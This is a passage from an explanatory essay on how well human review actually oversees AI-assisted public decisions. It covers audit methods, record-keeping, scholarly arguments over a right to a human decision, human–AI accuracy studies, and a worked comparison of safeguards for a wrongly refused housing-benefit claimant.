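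The overall catch rate depends heavily on which errors the office chose to plant. With 40 invented facts and 10 missing ones, the same reviewers would have caught about 65%. A manager who wants a good result can plant obvious mistakes, so someone outside the team should choose the errors, preferably in the same proportions as those the tool makes. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 50 errors, so the office also has to count how often reviewers overturn correct recommendations.

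Reviewers may recognise a planted case, for example by its old dates, and warn one another. They may then look careful in the audit without reading real files any more closely. The office must also keep planted errors from reaching real claimants, so it should plant them in copies rather than in live cases.

### Deciding a sample again

Planted errors test only whether reviewers catch the kinds of mistakes that somebody thought to plant. To find other mistakes, the office can take a random sample of finished cases and ask other officials to decide them from the source files, without seeing the AI's output or the original decision. Unlike the influence measure, which hides the output before the decision, this check can also find people whose cases went wrong.

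Suppose the second officials disagree with the original decision in 30 of 100 cases. Officials also disagree with one another when no AI is involved, so the office has a third group decide the same 100 files, again without the output. The second and third groups disagree in only 12. The difference between 30 and 12 suggests that something in the original process, probably the AI, affected many of the decisions. If most of the 30 were refusals where the second officials would have granted the request, the office should reopen those cases.

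The second official may be wrong. For a judgement such as whether an asylum claimant is credible, there may be no independent way to know, so the check measures consistency better than accuracy. It also takes a lot of time. At 12 minutes a file, deciding each of 100 applications two more times takes 40 hours. An office could make its results look better by choosing simple cases, or by leaving the refusal letter in the file where the second official will see it.

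### What records does an organisation need?

Many organisations have little documentation of human oversight beyond the names of the people responsible for it. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from a privacy professionals' association, reports that teams often point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A chart shows who could have reviewed a case, but not whether anyone did.

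The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) requires agencies to set out, for each use of AI, what a reviewer has to check, who may do the review and who gives final approval. Where appropriate, agencies also keep a log of reviews and have a process for auditing it. Before releasing anything, reviewers should be able to say honestly that they are responsible for it if it is wrong. In many cases, however, Oregon accepts an ordinary sign-off as evidence of review. That is reasonable for an internal memo, but a signature on a benefit refusal does not show that anyone checked the decision. Oregon requires more detailed safeguards for higher-risk uses.

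To show that a reviewer decided a particular person's case, an organisation would need to keep:

- the AI output exactly as the reviewer saw it, and the time it appeared
- the source documents the reviewer opened, and for how long
- any view the reviewer recorded before seeing the output
- the reviewer's reasons, with references to the file, including when they agreed with the AI
- the reviewer's training, authority and number of cases that day

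The organisation would also need the results of its audits and a record of what it changed in response. The reviewer has to write down the reasons when making the decision, since plausible ones are easy to produce afterwards.

Article 26 requires organisations to keep the logs that a high-risk system generates for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. That minimum may be too short for a dispute. The Hesse data protection commissioner took 20 months to reject OQ's complaint about SCHUFA, and the court case came after that.

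Detailed records can also be used against the organisation that keeps them. If Leila complains, the log may show that the recruiter had her application open for six seconds and never reached page three. An employer might prefer not to have that log, but having no evidence of the review is also risky. Uber lost in the Amsterdam appeal court because it could not show what its reviewers had contributed.

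## Should the law require a person at all?

Careful human review takes time, and an organisation has to pay for audits to find out whether it works. A law could drop the requirement for human review and protect people in other ways. The UK has largely done this by permitting most automated decisions with safeguards. Whether that is wise depends on what the person is meant to do, which lawmakers rarely specify. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine possible roles, some of which, such as preserving a job or slowing the system down, have little to do with good decisions.

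Someone whose benefit claim fails might want a person involved to catch errors, show respect, answer for the outcome or hear their side. Only some of these reasons require a person in every case.

### What is the person for?

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud. It sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often didn't check. If they didn't reply, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involved. According to Crootof and colleagues, an audit later found that 93% of these automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, and a 44% error rate is still terrible. But the figures suggest that even poor reviewers can remove many of a bad system's mistakes.

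Review on request would have helped few of these people, because many didn't know that the agency had accused them. People also don't contest mistakes in their own favour. Catching errors is therefore a reason to review every case, or at least every refusal, unless the system makes very few errors.

The argument from respect has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, letting a machine make an important decision about someone treats them as a collection of data, so a person must decide every such case. Binns (2022) makes the related argument, in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, that only human judgement can assess a case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier ones. The strong version requires a person who really considers the case, since a glance at Leila's application showed her little respect. In the weak version, the person matters because they can take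 account of unusual circumstances or let someone respond, which they could also do on request rather than in every case.

A manager can be accountable for a system's decisions without anyone reviewing each case. A reviewer who lacks the time or authority to change anything may become what the researcher M.C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash.

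The law can also give people a chance to be heard when they ask for one. In Arkansas, Catherine Taylor was denied federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when a person looked into the result. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that individuals should have a right to contest AI decisions, modelled on the US constitutional right to due process.

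### The case against a right to a human decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) considers these reasons and finds that none justifies a general right. People are inconsistent and biased too, and their reasoning is also opaque, which is easy to overlook because it is familiar. He also doubts that a human decision is more respectful. A benefits claimant may find it humiliating to have a powerful stranger judge their finances in a few minutes, and may prefer an impersonal machine. This is plausible for routine claims but less so for an asylum claimant who wants another person to believe them.

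Huq's main example of people making a system worse comes from US federal courts, where judges once had to follow sentencing guidelines that worked like a simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, almost doubling in some places. Some studies also found wider racial disparities. Different sentences are not necessarily wrong, and Huq accepts that judging a disparity requires a view of what punishment is for. Racial disparities between similar defendants are harder to defend.

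He also rejects a right to human review that covers only refusals. Reviewers would reverse some correct refusals, and the people who asked for review would not always be those who had been wrongly refused. Many benefit rules depend on a fixed list of facts, so a claimant's other circumstances could not change the result. This last argument does not apply to Taylor, whose problem was a false record. Huq would rather improve the system for everyone, through a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

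Solove and Matsumi object in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2023) that human flaws do not make machines an improvement, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. An official might accept a late claim from someone whose mother had just died. Huq replies that nobody has a right to mercy. But if the rules allow late claims for a "good reason", the official is applying the law rather than showing mercy, and the claimant is entitled to have a person or a machine judge the reason properly.

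### Do people and AI decide better together?

The best-known evidence that a person can lower accuracy is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It found that people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by an average of 0.23 standard deviations (0.27 for tasks that involved a decision).

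The average includes cases where adding a person to the AI improved accuracy and cases where it reduced it. In one experiment the review describes, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and an AI with 73%. Together they managed 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. When the task was identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI again scored 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

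A legislator deciding whether to add a reviewer to an AI system should therefore ask how good the reviewers are at that particular task. The overall average does not show whether adding one would help, because it compares the combination with the AI alone in some experiments and with people alone in others.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) reported on 420 papers about generative AI, which AI agents had found and analysed. Again, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, this time by 0.35 standard deviations. The second result comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. If models keep improving, more casework may come to resemble the hotel-review experiment than the bird experiment.

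The losses are not inevitable. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people working with GPT-4o, now an old model, outperformed GPT-4o alone. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the studies in the 2024 review and found tentative evidence of better results where participants learned whether they had been right. A caseworker who refuses a claim may never learn whether the refusal was right. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this was only a correlation. A benefits office might use software to calculate a claimant's income and have a caseworker judge only whether the claimant had a good reason for claiming late, instead of checking everything.

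Accuracy is not the only goal, and Vaccaro and colleagues limit their conclusion to the kinds of performance that researchers had measured. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) points out that a person and an AI can do better together than either does alone and still do badly. Their average performance can also improve while they make more mistakes about one group. Accuracy also does not show whether a decision was lawful or whether anyone will be held accountable for it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that public agencies also need to give reasons that people can understand and keep records that a court can review.

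These goals can justify requiring a person even if that makes decisions slightly less accurate, but they don't justify requiring one who merely approves the system's output, which achieves none of them. A legislature that requires human decisions out of respect should also consider how many extra wrongful refusals it is willing to accept.

### Green's criticism of oversight rules

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents and concluded that the policies depend on oversight that most experiments suggest reviewers cannot reliably provide. He argues that the policies also cause harm, because an agency can use the promise of human oversight to justify a system it should not have adopted.

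Austria's employment service praised the precision of an algorithm that helped decide what support jobseekers received. When the public objected, the service described the algorithm as only a "second opinion". In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief and the companies that supplied the technology blamed the officers who used it, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. But the chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the officers, because they chose to put the system into use.

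He also finds a contradiction in a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which let judges consider a computer-generated risk score as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green asks why a court would use a score that may never change a sentence. The same objection applies to OPM's condition that an official would reach the same result from the source documents, and to any ban on critical inputs. One answer is that a tool can save time without changing outcomes, for instance by finding the right page in a file. The agency would still need evidence that outcomes stayed the same.

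Green proposes that an agency justify a system in writing before using it. He would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by police. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is. Software could make most decisions that need little discretion if it had passed rigorous tests. People alone would make decisions that need a lot of discretion if the tool was unreliable. For cases in between, the agency would have to show in experiments, first with members of the public and then with staff, that the tool improved people's decisions. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, approves surveillance technology before city departments use it.

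This puts responsibility on the managers who choose the system, but it would not catch a caseworker who pastes a claimant's letter into a chatbot without telling anyone. The agency might also have to repeat the experiments each time the supplier updated the model.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, criticise the phrase "human in the loop". They trace the loop to remotely controlled machines, where sensors send information back and motors receive instructions. Decisions about people have no such circuit, so the phrase does not describe what the reviewer sees or can change. They compare its use to greenwashing, and advise readers to ask for evidence that the person has any effect. An organisation could test for that effect by planting errors in the system's outputs or by hiding the outputs from the reviewer.

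Ji argues that research on oversight usually focuses on the professional operating the system and should also examine whether the person affected can understand and question the decision. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right "has failed on all counts" and wants human involvement "before, after, and above the loop" as well as in it. In a benefits office, that might mean consulting claimants about the system's design, letting them contest its decisions and having an outside body supervise it.

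### Four ways to protect one claimant

Suppose Rosa applies for housing benefit. A language model reads her bank statements, counts a £900 loan from her brother as earnings and recommends refusal because her income is too high. It recommends refusing 999 other people that month, and 100 of these 1,000 recommendations are wrong.

If a person reviews every refusal and catches 30% of the errors, 70 of every 100 people wrongly refused still lose their claims. Rosa's chances are probably worse than average, because her statement shows a £900 payment but may not show that it was a loan. If the reviewer misses the mistake, she can't pay her rent, and the reviewer may get the blame.

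If the office instead refuses the claims automatically and lets people contest the refusals, Rosa can explain the payment. But first she has to work out what went wrong, and she has no benefit while she waits. If one in five of the 100 wrongly refused claimants contest and the office corrects 80% of their cases, 16 people would be helped and 84 would still be wrongly refused. 37.5% of the wrongly refused would have to contest for this approach to correct as many errors as reviewing every refusal.

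Testing before use might reveal that the model mistakes loans for earnings. If fixing this and similar faults halves the errors, 50 wrongful refusals remain. Rosa benefits without having to do anything, if the test included claims like hers. Claimants with unusual finances are more likely to be among the 50.

Under a ban, staff read the statements themselves. They might make fewer or more mistakes than the model, and the office will not know which unless it has measured both. Everyone probably waits longer for a decision.

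| Safeguard | Wrongful refusals left | Who bears the cost of remaining errors |
|---|---|---|
| Review of every refusal | 70 | Claimants whose errors reviewers miss, and reviewers who take the blame |
| Right to contest | 84 | Mostly claimants who don't contest |
| Testing before use | 50 | Claimants whose circumstances the test missed |
| Ban | Unknown | Claimants whom staff wrongly refuse |

With any of these safeguards, taxpayers bear the cost when the office pays someone who doesn't qualify.

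The figure of one in five is a guess. Huq expects wealth, knowledge and social class to predict who appeals, but he gives no data. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that the EU rule that preceded Article 22 was hardly applied, which shows that a right can exist for years and help few people. Knowing the overall share of people who contest decisions would not be enough to judge the safeguard either. If 100 of the 1,000 refused claimants contest, they could include all 100 whom the office wronged, or none of them.

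A right to contest a decision also loses much of its value if AI prepares the response. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada to cut the time for a ruling on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. An AI tool would read the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommend an outcome. A human referee would sign the document if they agreed, but otherwise would have to revise it, and the department would investigate the discrepancy. Someone who had asked for a hearing so that a person would consider their case might get five minutes of that person's attention.

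The office can combine the safeguards. If testing halves the 100 errors, reviewers catch 30% of the rest and a fifth of the remaining claimants contest, about 29 wrongful refusals are left. This estimate is optimistic, because the errors that survive testing are likely to be the hardest for reviewers to spot. Rosa would benefit most if the office asked her about the £900 before refusing her claim. Asking would take a caseworker a few minutes, and she wouldn't have to know that she had a right to contest.
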